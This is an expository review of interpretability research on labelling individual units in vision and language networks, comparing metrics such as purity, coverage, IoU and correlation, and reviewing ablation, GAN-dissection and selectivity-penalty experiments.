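A unit's purity is the share of the inputs activating it that contain the concept, and false alarms reduce it. Its coverage is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate it, and misses reduce it. Most papers call these proportions precision and recall, but they differ on which is which. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, treat the unit as a classifier of images and call purity "precision". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* treats the label as a prediction of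 the unit's activity and calls purity "recall".

### One butterfly unit, several scores

Gale and colleagues studied an AlexNet trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They recorded 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers while it processed the 721,536 images it classified correctly. They compared several measures of selectivity on the same units.

One measure, from a 2015 study by Zhou and others, is purity among the 60 images that activate a unit most. That study called a unit an object detector if its purity exceeded 0.75. Another, which Morcos and others used in 2018, is class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS). It compares a unit's average activation on a class, $\mu_A$, with its average on all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

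$$\mathrm{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

A third measure, maximum informedness, uses the threshold that best separates the class from everything else. It adds the unit's coverage to the share of other images that stay below the threshold, then subtracts 1.

Unit 1199 in layer fc6 looks like a detector of Monarch butterflies on some measures and a poor one on others.

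| Measure for unit 1199 and Monarch butterflies | Result |
|---|---|
| Purity among the 60 most activating images | 0.98 |
| CCMAS | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Coverage at the top-60 threshold | 0.05 |
| Monarch images with zero activation | 5.8% |

Fifty-nine of the top 60 images show Monarchs, and the unit's average activation is about 24 times as high on Monarchs as on other images. But the dataset has 1,241 Monarchs, so the top 60 include fewer than one in twenty of them. If IoU were computed over images instead of pixels, the unit's score at this threshold would be 59/(60 + 1,241 − 59), or 0.048.

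A lower threshold reduces the misses but adds false alarms. Gale and colleagues report that, at the threshold that maximises informedness, over 99% of the images that activate the unit are not Monarchs. Their other figures imply slightly under 99%, but both numbers are so high largely because only 0.17% of the images are Monarchs. An informedness of 0.82 means that the unit is active on at least 82% of Monarchs and on no more than about 12% of other images. If Monarchs and other images were equally common, at least 88% of the images above the threshold would be Monarchs. The unit therefore carries a lot of information about Monarchs, even though most of the images that activate it show something else.

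CCMAS gives the highest scores of these measures. In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units score above 0.9 on it, but only 14 have a purity above 0.9. If a unit is inactive on most images, its average activation outside the class is close to zero, so a modest average inside the class is enough for a high score. A unit that responds to only one image in the dataset scores a perfect 1 for that image's class.

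Unit 31 in fc7 has the highest CCMAS of any hidden unit, 0.94, but only 11 of its 100 most activating images belong to the class it was scored for. Unit 0 in the same layer scores 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top images is "orangutan". Across all the units, purity had a correlation of only 0.38 with CCMAS and 0.15 with maximum informedness.

None of the hidden units was a grandmother cell, meaning a unit that responds more strongly to every member of one class than to any image of another class. The closest was another Monarch unit, which responded to 8% of Monarchs more strongly than to any image of another class. Gale and colleagues conclude that the units respond to unknown features that are weakly correlated with object classes. "Weakly" understates the correlation for unit 1199, but none of the units was as exclusive to one class as the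 word "detector" suggests.

### Bus detectors and buses

Gale and colleagues also examined 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in three networks. They tested the units on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 from the three bus classes.

| Network and training data | Unit | IoU for "bus" | Buses among the top 100 images | Average activation on buses | Average activation on other images |
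|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 824 | 0.17 | 27 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 20 | 0.15 | 53 | 157.6 | 15.2 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 494 | 0.11 | 0 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 582 | 0.08 | 58 | 125.7 | 22.0 |

A random set of 100 images would contain 0.3 bus images on average, so 53 bus images are strong evidence of an association. But none of the 49 units had more than 58 bus images in its top 100. Units also rank differently by IoU than by purity. Unit 494 has the highest IoU for "bus" in its network, yet none of its top 100 images is from a bus class.

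The change of dataset may explain part of this. Network Dissection scored these units on Broden's pixels, while Gale and colleagues used whole ImageNet photographs, and labels can easily change between collections, as the last section showed. ImageNet also gives each photograph only one class, so a response to a bus in the background of a photograph labelled "traffic light" would count as a false alarm. Even so, unit 494's average activation is three times as high on buses as on other images, which fits a unit that responds moderately to buses and more strongly to something else.

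Another common way to name a unit is to generate images that activate it as strongly as possible and ask people what they see. When Gale and colleagues did this, at least 80% of participants saw a familiar object in the images for 59% of AlexNet's output units, but for only 4.3% of conv5 units and 3.1% of fc6 units. For those fc6 units, the object people named matched the class of the most activating photograph only 23% of the time.

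### A common form for 18 metrics

With so many measures in use, researchers need a way to judge the measures themselves. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* expresses 18 of them in one form. For a unit $k$, the list $a_k$ contains its activation on every input in the probing dataset. For a label $t$, the list $c_t$ records whether each input contains the concept. Every metric is then a function of these two lists:

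$$\text{score} = s(a_k, c_t)$$

Evaluations can differ in the metric, the source of $c_t$ (annotators, a model or generated images), what each entry refers to (a whole image, a pixel or a token), and the inputs. Network Dissection, for instance, uses IoU with annotators' pixel-level labels.

Bau and colleagues checked their labels by showing raters only a unit's most activating images and asking whether a phrase fit, which measures only purity. A broader label such as "vehicle" would do at least as well on that test as "airplane", because every airplane is a vehicle.

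In a toy example, six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pets" neuron is active on the first three.

| Label | Purity (the paper's "recall") | Coverage (the paper's "precision") | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Purity cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", and coverage cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU gives "pet" the single highest score.

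### Deliberately spoiled labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned the two errors in this example into tests. In the missing-labels test, they randomly delete half of a concept's positive labels, which makes the concept too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add positive labels to random inputs until the concept has twice as many, which makes it too broad. A metric passes if its score drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in each test, both on real units and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

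They also tested the metrics on units whose function is known, such as a classifier's output units. They scored every pairing of a unit with a label and checked whether the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones. They reported the area under the precision–recall curve, not the percentage of units that receive the correct label. This area is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for random guessing.

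| Metric | Units whose score drops with missing labels | Units whose score drops with extra labels | Ranking of known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Coverage | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
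| Purity | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

The first five metrics in the table are the only ones of the 18 that passed. Correlation measures how closely activation and concept rise and fall together over all inputs. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages, which makes it sensitive to a unit's average activation. AUPRC is the area under a precision–recall curve for a single unit and label. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of purity and coverage, and it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU:

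$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}}$$

Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 inputs contain a concept and a unit is active on exactly those 10. After the extra-labels test adds 10 false positives, accuracy drops only from 1 to 0.999, because the other 9,980 inputs still count as correct. IoU drops to 0.5 and correlation to 0.71.

Coverage does almost as well as IoU on units of known function, even though it fails the missing-labels test. This may be because the wrong labels in that comparison are seldom narrower versions of the right one, an error that coverage does not detect. Labels that are too narrow are a more serious risk in a hidden layer, where a unit may respond to several things.

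Newer benchmarks can share this weakness. CoSy, which *LINE* (2026) describes, generates pictures of what a label names and checks whether they activate the unit more than ordinary photographs do. For the pets neuron, generated dogs would all produce high activations, so "dog" would score as well as "pet". Both CoSy metrics fail the missing-labels test. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests combining generated images, which work well for measuring coverage, with a separate measure of purity.

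### A good ranking can still pick a poor description

These results support using IoU to choose between labels, but they don't show that the highest-scoring label is a good description, because the tests only compare correct labels with spoiled ones. For example, if the candidate labels for the pets neuron didn't include "pet", "dog" would score highest, with an IoU of 0.67.

IoU also doesn't depend on how active a unit is once it passes the threshold. Suppose five of 1,000 images contain airplanes, and two units each pass the threshold on three of those five and on two images without airplanes. Both units have an IoU of 3/7, or 0.43. The first unit's activation is 10 on the three airplane images and 4 on the other two, while the second unit's is 4 on the airplane images and 10 on the other two. If both units are at zero on every other image, the first unit's correlation with "airplane" is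 0.74 and the second's is 0.34.

This loss of information probably explains why correlation outperformed IoU on the known units. IoU also had an advantage in the comparison, because Oikarinen, Yan and Weng chose the activation threshold that worked best on a small validation set of units in each setting, whereas Network Dissection uses the same percentage for every network. But the comparison ranked pairs from different units together, so IoU's ceiling for large and small concepts may have lowered its result.

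Computing the correlation requires checking every input for the concept, which is expensive when people do the checking. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that testing one label for one unit this way costs about $600. Their raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. At that error rate, if 10 of 10,000 images contained a concept, raters would recognise about nine of them and wrongly report the concept in about 1,300 others.

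They reduced the cost by showing raters mostly images where the unit was very active and a cheap vision model predicted the concept. They then weighted the images to correct for this oversampling, so the estimate still described the whole dataset. Tests on "top and random" inputs also oversample strong activations but omit the correction, which is why correlation fails the extra-labels test when researchers compute it on those inputs.

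The new sampling and a statistical model of rater errors cut the cost of the full study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. The best labels came from Linear Explanations, which describes a unit with a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". This fits the evidence that one concept is often too few, and the weights let a single label describe both strong and weak responses.

### Can people predict a unit's activity?

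A label might score poorly because its wording is wrong, even though people could understand the unit from examples. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people understand units without using labels. They showed participants nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. Participants then chose which of two new images they thought would activate the unit more, so random guessing would be right half the time.

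The study covered 767 units in nine image networks, with about 30 participants per unit. When the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's activity, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time. Units in the newest and largest networks were no easier to predict than those in GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison.

For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by taking the new images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation instead of the extremes. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and almost to chance when the reference images were synthetic pictures designed to activate the unit. Units that people predicted well at the extremes did not necessarily remain predictable in the harder tasks.

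One possible explanation is that the moderately activating images formed a separate group with a different meaning from the reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign of this in the activations, which tapered off smoothly without a second peak. But a mixture of groups can still produce a smooth distribution, as the polysemantic units in ResNet18 suggest. The experiment also measures what people can learn from eighteen pictures in a short task, so they might do better with a well-written label.

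### Confident explanations of language-model neurons

In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of sample texts. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 explanations that scored at least 0.8, a level only 0.6% of the neurons reached. For each explanation, they generated sentences containing words that fitted it and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether those words fitted the explanation.

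Coverage averaged 0.64 and purity 0.50, for an F1-score of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real ones were far better than chance, but their predictions were still often wrong. One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, a much lower threshold than Network Dissection's top 0.5%, so some of the false alarms may be very weak responses.

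The original scores missed these errors because they used only ten texts per neuron, five with its strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose an explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to "2000". The top texts all contain "2000", so the mistake doesn't show up in them. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the five random texts have about a 0.5% chance of including it. The explanation would therefore nearly always get a perfect score, despite being wrong about one of the two years.

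Among the 300 explanations, the F1-score had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score. All 300 had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, and within that range a higher score didn't indicate a more accurate explanation. The scores could still be informative over their full range.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used each neuron as that neuron's explanation implied. They gave it a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" while setting selected neurons to the values they had for the year 2000, and checked whether the answer became 2001. On most tasks, neurons selected by GPT-4's scores had about as much effect as randomly selected ones. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, but only in groups of hundreds, and no single neuron changed the answer.

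### Scores that do not depend on the label

Predictions made without the label can also score higher than predictions based on it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. The data files list each neuron's most activating texts first, so Chen used a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts and none in the rest. The rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the explanations. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which favours the rule, but the result shows that a modest score on such a test need not reflect any understanding of the neuron.

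Stored tests of sparse autoencoder features have a similar flaw. In one common test, a language model sees short passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the explanation. In passages that activate the feature, the activation is usually strongest at the centre. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the central word was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models reached 0.838. The stored data omit the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. Placing the marks at random in the non-activating passages lowered the rule's accuracy to 0.880.

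*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that the choice of text, sampling method, explaining model and wording together accounted for more variation in scores than the type of sparse autoencoder did. Comparisons between methods are therefore hard to interpret unless they use the same test.

Chen recommends reporting each score beside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and repeating the test with explanations shuffled between features. On ordinary passages cut at random points, one model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the correct explanation and 0.013 when it was given a shuffled one. The explanations help to predict activity without the shortcut, although a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation.

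## What happens when labelled units are removed

IoU does not take the network's output into account, so finding out whether the network uses a unit requires an intervention, usually ablation. Researchers fix the unit at a constant value, run the network on test images without retraining it, and record how the output changes. If the network relies on the unit to recognise airplanes, it should get worse at recognising things that involve airplanes.

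The constant that replaces a unit's output affects the result. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero, although the average seems more neutral. They tested this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One possible reason is that a unit may never output its average. For example, a ReLU unit that outputs 0 for 95% of inputs and 10 for the rest has an average of 0.5, but later layers usually receive 0 from it.

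In a layer without ReLU, zero may be an unusual activation. Some of the damage from setting a unit to zero could then come from giving later layers an input that did not occur in training, rather than from losing the unit's information. Replacing the unit's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen image would avoid this for a single unit, but replacing many units at once can still produce an abnormal combination of values.

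### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested whether removing the units that respond most selectively to one class harms a network most. They used a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They measured each unit's selectivity as its CCMAS for the class that activates it most, then removed the unit and measured how much the network's error increased over the whole test set.

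A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage its removal caused. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where the more selective units mattered less. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than others. Depth could explain part of the negative correlation, because early layers are less selective and removing their units does more harm. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each layer, early layers accounted for most of it. Later layers, where object detectors are most common, showed no relationship, so the overall negative correlation does not describe them.

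Morcos and colleagues nevertheless suggested that highly selective units may harm a network, and that studying what activates single units may mislead researchers. They had other evidence that good networks depend little on any one unit. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, the five that performed best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that performed worst. They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels or grass, so their result might not extend to the units that Network Dissection labels.

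If removing a unit has little effect, the network may not use that unit, or other units may do the same job. Suppose three airplane units each add 2 points to a network's score for "airfield", and "airfield" leads the next-best class by 3 points. Removing any one unit reduces the lead to 1 and leaves the answer unchanged, but removing two puts "airfield" behind. Testing the units one at a time would suggest that none of them matters, even though the network cannot recognise the airfield without them.

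Duplication of this kind does occur. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some features in several units. The network it studied could recover to within four percentage points of its original performance after losing about 80% of the filters in its most important layers. Network Dissection's counts are further evidence of duplication, since many units in a layer often share one label.

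### Losses on particular classes

An average over all classes can also hide the effect. If a network sorts photographs into 365 scenes and loses 50 points of accuracy on one of them, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and recorded the loss for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and the Places scene photographs.

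Unit 115 in AlexNet's conv5 layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50%. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy by more than 10% on at least one class, while removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%.

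Among 365 classes, the one that loses the most accuracy will look badly affected even if removing a unit only changes some close decisions at random. Places has 200 test images per class. If removing a unit changed whether a random 5% of them were classified correctly, with gains as likely as losses, the worst-hit class would typically lose about 5 percentage points. The losses for beds and waterfalls are far larger.

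Zhou and colleagues also ran a control that addresses this problem. They randomly rotated the layer's axes, as in the earlier test of the unit basis, and removed one rotated direction at a time. The worst-hit class lost less than when they removed real units, although they searched for the worst class in the same way.

The classes that lose the most accuracy when a unit is removed can also show what it contributes. In the ImageNet version of AlexNet, removing a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background reduced accuracy most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. These classes have little in common except lettering, so the unit is unlikely to be a detector for a single class. But a unit may respond to more than one concept. Removing the bed unit could reduce accuracy on bedrooms partly because the unit also responds to other things in them, such as pillows or lamps. Researchers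 could check this by comparing the drop in accuracy on bedroom photographs with and without a visible bed.

Zhou and colleagues found that removing a unit with a higher concept IoU tended to cause a larger loss on its worst-hit class, but the relationship was weaker than for class selectivity. They then trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets to predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most, and tested it on the units of two others. It was right for 38.7% of units when it used their IoUs with all of Broden's concepts and for 38.1% when it used their selectivities for the 365 classes. Each network has 256 conv5 units, so the difference is about three of the 512 units tested.

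Both results are far above chance, and the first is direct evidence that overlap scores carry information about how a network uses its units. However, the classifier had every concept's score for each unit and could learn from the training networks which concepts go with which scenes, so a single label would probably be less predictive.

### The units behind "ski resort"

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 512 units. For each of the 365 scenes, they ranked the units by how much accuracy on that scene fell when they removed each one alone. In their main example, ski resorts, the four units that ranked highest respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

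| Units removed | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column gives equal weight to ski resorts and to all other scenes, so guessing would score 50% and the drops in score understate the losses. If the network's answer counts as "ski resort" only when that is its first choice, it will rarely give that answer for other scenes. A score of 81.4% then means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. This falls to about 28% without the four units and about 7% without the twenty.

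Results for the other scenes were similar. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on different images, so luck in choosing the units cannot explain such a large drop.

The last row of the table supports a weaker conclusion. With only 20 units left, the network can still tell a ski resort from an average scene, but it misclassifies almost everything. Most of the scenes it has to reject, such as kitchens and car parks, look nothing like a ski resort, so 20 units may be enough to reject them.

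Bau and colleagues chose these units because removing them caused damage, and looked at their labels afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that important units often have sensible labels, but it doesn't test whether units with sensible labels are important, because a snow unit that had no effect on the network's output would not have been chosen. To test that, researchers would have to choose units by label and then remove them.

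In the paper, units that ranked among the top four for more scenes also tended to have higher IoUs. But the 365 scenes provide 1,460 places in the top four, nearly three for every unit in the layer, so a unit can rank highly for a scene without being essential to it.

### Removing and adding objects in generated images

Image generators allow a better test than classifiers because the objects appear in their output. When researchers remove a snow unit from a classifier, they can observe only that it misses ski resorts, and have to infer that it does so because it can no longer detect snow. After removing tree units from a generator, they can count the trees that remain in its images.

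Bau and colleagues removed tree units from a GAN that generates pictures of churches. In one layer of 512 units, they set the 20 with the highest IoU for "tree" to zero. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and where a tree had hidden part of a building, the generator filled in walls and windows.

The overlap itself explains part of this result. If a unit is active only around trees, setting it to zero cannot change the buildings or the rest of the image much. But a high overlap does not guarantee that plausible walls will replace the trees. The generator could equally have produced a blur or a tree of another colour.

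Switching units on avoids the problem. *GAN Dissection* defines the average causal effect of a set of units $U$ on a concept $c$ as

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $x_i$ is an image generated with the units forced on, $x_a$ is the same image with them forced off, and $s_c$ records whether a segmentation model finds the concept at a given place. There are far too many sets of 20 units to try them all. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1, starting from its IoU with the concept, and adjusted the weights to increase the effect while penalising large ones.

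Forcing on 20 door units at one point in a church picture often made a door appear there, in a size and style that suited the building. This worked best where there was already a window or brickwork. The same change had almost no visible effect in the sky or on a tree, because later layers suppressed it. The door units can therefore cause a door, but whether one appears also depends on the rest of the network.

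Some objects were also hard to remove. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Switching off the units for tables or chairs made them smaller or sparser but rarely removed them entirely. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator learned chairs as a required part of a conference room, since every training picture would have had some. Bedroom windows were equally hard to remove.

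In another experiment, people labelled units and correctly predicted what removing them would do. Researchers looked at the ten images that most activated each unit in a layer and chose 20 units that seemed to cause visual flaws. Removing those units improved a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14, where lower is better. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Raters preferred the repaired images to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random removals.

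These are the best demonstrations that a label can identify something a network uses. But they involve groups of units, and Bau and colleagues say that an object tends to depend on more than one unit. They also involve generators. A classifier doesn't have to represent everything in a picture, so a generator's reliance on tree units does not show that a classifier relies on its own tree units.

### Training networks without selective units

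Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that its other parts have learned to rely on. It cannot show whether the network needed such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing what networks are rewarded for during training:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \cdot \text{average selectivity}$$

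Training reduces the loss, so a positive $\alpha$ makes units more selective for particular classes and a negative $\alpha$ makes them less selective. The selectivity index is again CCMAS, calculated for the class that activates each unit most on average.

In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12, with no significant difference in accuracy from the unpenalised network. At an index of 0.35, the class that activates a unit most does so about 2.1 times as strongly as the others, and at 0.12 the ratio is about 1.3. In a smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every setting, and the strongest reward lowered ResNet18's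 accuracy to about 25%.

The index measures preference for classes, but penalizing it also affects units that detect concepts. A unit that responded perfectly to grass, and to nothing else, would have an index of about 0.33 if half the classes always had equal amounts of grass and the others had none. Networks with an average index of 0.12 can therefore contain few units that each detect a single concept, unless the concept is about equally common in every class.

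The penalty might move a network's selectivity from single units to mixtures of units instead of reducing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures in each network. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not simply moved into mixtures. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the best mixtures stayed about as selective as before. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this to how close these layers are to the output. In these layers, where object detectors are usually most common, information about classes may therefore have moved from single units into mixtures.

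The experiment shows that selective units are not necessary for good classification. It does not show whether an ordinary network uses the selective units it has, because a network trained under a penalty may solve the task in another way. The final accuracy also does not show what selectivity does during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes that, apart from one set of controls, Leavitt and Morcos did not examine how the importance of selectivity changes over that period.

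### Information that a language model has but may not use

The best-known labelled unit in a language model is the "sentiment neuron", which Radford and colleagues described in 2017. This neuron, in a network they had trained to predict text, tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used the network's activations to train a sentiment classifier. Removing the sentiment neuron made little difference to the classifier's performance and could even improve it. A classifier that used 100 random neurons did better than one that used the sentiment neuron alone.

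This is good evidence that the network holds information about sentiment in many neurons. It is weaker evidence about how the network uses the neuron, because the test measured how well a separate classifier could read sentiment from the activations. The network was trained to predict the next piece of text, and removing the neuron might affect those predictions even if the classifier still works without it.

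Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two questions. They studied grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense in nine languages, using multilingual BERT, which represents each word with 768 neurons per layer. They ranked the neurons by importance for each property in three ways. Two rankings came from classifiers trained to predict the property, and the third compared each neuron's average activation between groups of words, such as singular and plural.

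Researchers first tested how well classifiers could predict a property from BERT's top neurons under different rankings. The result depended heavily on the classifier. In some cases, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than another did with its own best neurons. The researchers then changed the values of the top neurons inside BERT and measured how this affected its predictions with respect to the property. Ranking neurons by a simple comparison of averages, which had not stood out in the first test, was best at finding neurons that BERT used. The neurons that carried the information only partly overlapped with those that affected the output.

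That ranking may succeed partly because it favours neurons whose activations differ by a large absolute amount, and changing those neurons probably disturbs the later layers more. The selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues removes this advantage by dividing by the unit's overall activity. This could be one reason why a difference in averages predicted use in BERT while selectivity did not predict importance in image networks, although the two studies also measured different effects.

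### Freiesleben's reading and the best reply

Because of ablation results like these, Freiesleben doubts that single units meet his second condition, which is that they play the concept's role in prediction. He points out that removing units has little effect on overall performance, and he puts the loss on classes at around 8% on average and 50% in an extreme case. The 8% is presumably an average over each unit's worst-hit class, since the average over all classes is the overall loss. He infers that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would probably reduce its ability to detect airplanes only slightly, and he counts this against the view that those units represent airplanes.

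The strength of his argument depends on that inference, which is a prediction, not an experimental result. If the network relies on 37 units together, removing any one of them should cause only a small loss, but removing all 37 could still cause a large one. In the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied, removing the five most important units for a scene lowered accuracy on that scene by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random units made a negligible difference. In VGG-16, removing 20 of 512 units left the network almost unable to recognise most scenes.

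Those researchers chose units by how much damage removing them did, so a group that shared only a label might matter less. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) chose groups by what they respond to. Removing a network's face-selective units tended to reduce recognition accuracy most for the categories that activated those units most strongly, with a correlation of about −0.6 between activation and the change in accuracy. Together with the tree units in the church generator, this result makes a good case that groups of similar units can meet both of Freiesleben's conditions.

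However, his definition allows for groups of units, and he is disputing the claim about single units, where the evidence is closer to his view. He requires that a removal destroy the concept's role, and a network that loses 15% of its accuracy on bedrooms when its bed unit is removed still recognises many of them. A defender of single units could reasonably say that this test is too strict, because a unit may contribute to a decision without being indispensable, but would then be giving up the idea that the concept is stored in the unit.

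Freiesleben's prediction about ResNet would be easy to test. Researchers could remove all 37 airplane units and, in a separate run, 37 other units with similar activation levels and similar weights in the next layer. Each time, they could measure accuracy on photographs of airfields with and without airplanes. If the labels identify what the units contribute, removing the airplane units should reduce accuracy much more than removing the others, mostly on the photographs that show airplanes.

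## Evidence that concepts are spread over several units

Removing a group of related units usually harms a network far more than removing one of them, so it may be better to label the group. The rotation experiment does not rule this out, because it compared single units only with random mixtures of units, not with mixtures fitted to particular concepts.

Evidence that a concept is spread over several units is not evidence that a unit responds to several concepts, or vice versa. If a network had forty units that each responded only to airplanes, its airplane concept would be spread over all forty, but the label "airplane" would still be accurate for each unit.

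### Fitting a combination of units to each concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for the best mixture of units for each concept. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the 682 Broden concepts that annotators had outlined in the images. Each unit $k$ keeps its usual Network Dissection mask. Training then gives the unit a weight $w_k$ for the concept, and the combined mask contains every pixel where

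$$\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k] > 0$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere. A unit with a positive weight therefore adds its mask to the combined one, and a unit with a negative weight can remove pixels from it. For "car", a wheel unit and a windscreen unit might each have a weight of 1 and a bicycle unit a weight of −2, which would exclude the wheels of bicycles.

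The best weighted combination of units always does at least as well as the best single unit on the images used to fit the weights, because a single unit is a combination in which all the other weights are zero. With 256 weights and only 20 images of a concept, training can also fit accidental features of those images. Fong and Vedaldi therefore chose the weights and the best single unit on one set of images and compared the combination with the single unit on another.

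A repeat of the comparison used an easier task, deciding whether an image contains the concept at all. It covered 1,189 concepts and used each unit's average activation over the image.

| Concepts for which the combination did at least as well as one unit | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting it in the image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

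Many of the cases where a single unit outperformed a combination of units came from overfitting. In the conv5 detection task, the single unit did better on 133 concepts, and 103 of these had at most 20 training images. With more images, combinations would probably have outperformed single units more often.

The number of units that helped depended on the concept. In conv5, outlining worked best with 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Detection levelled off at about 15 units for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. Smaller groups may do nearly as well, since these figures only mark where extra units stopped helping. *Net2Vec* recommends 16 units for objects, and *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses a 16-unit version as a baseline.

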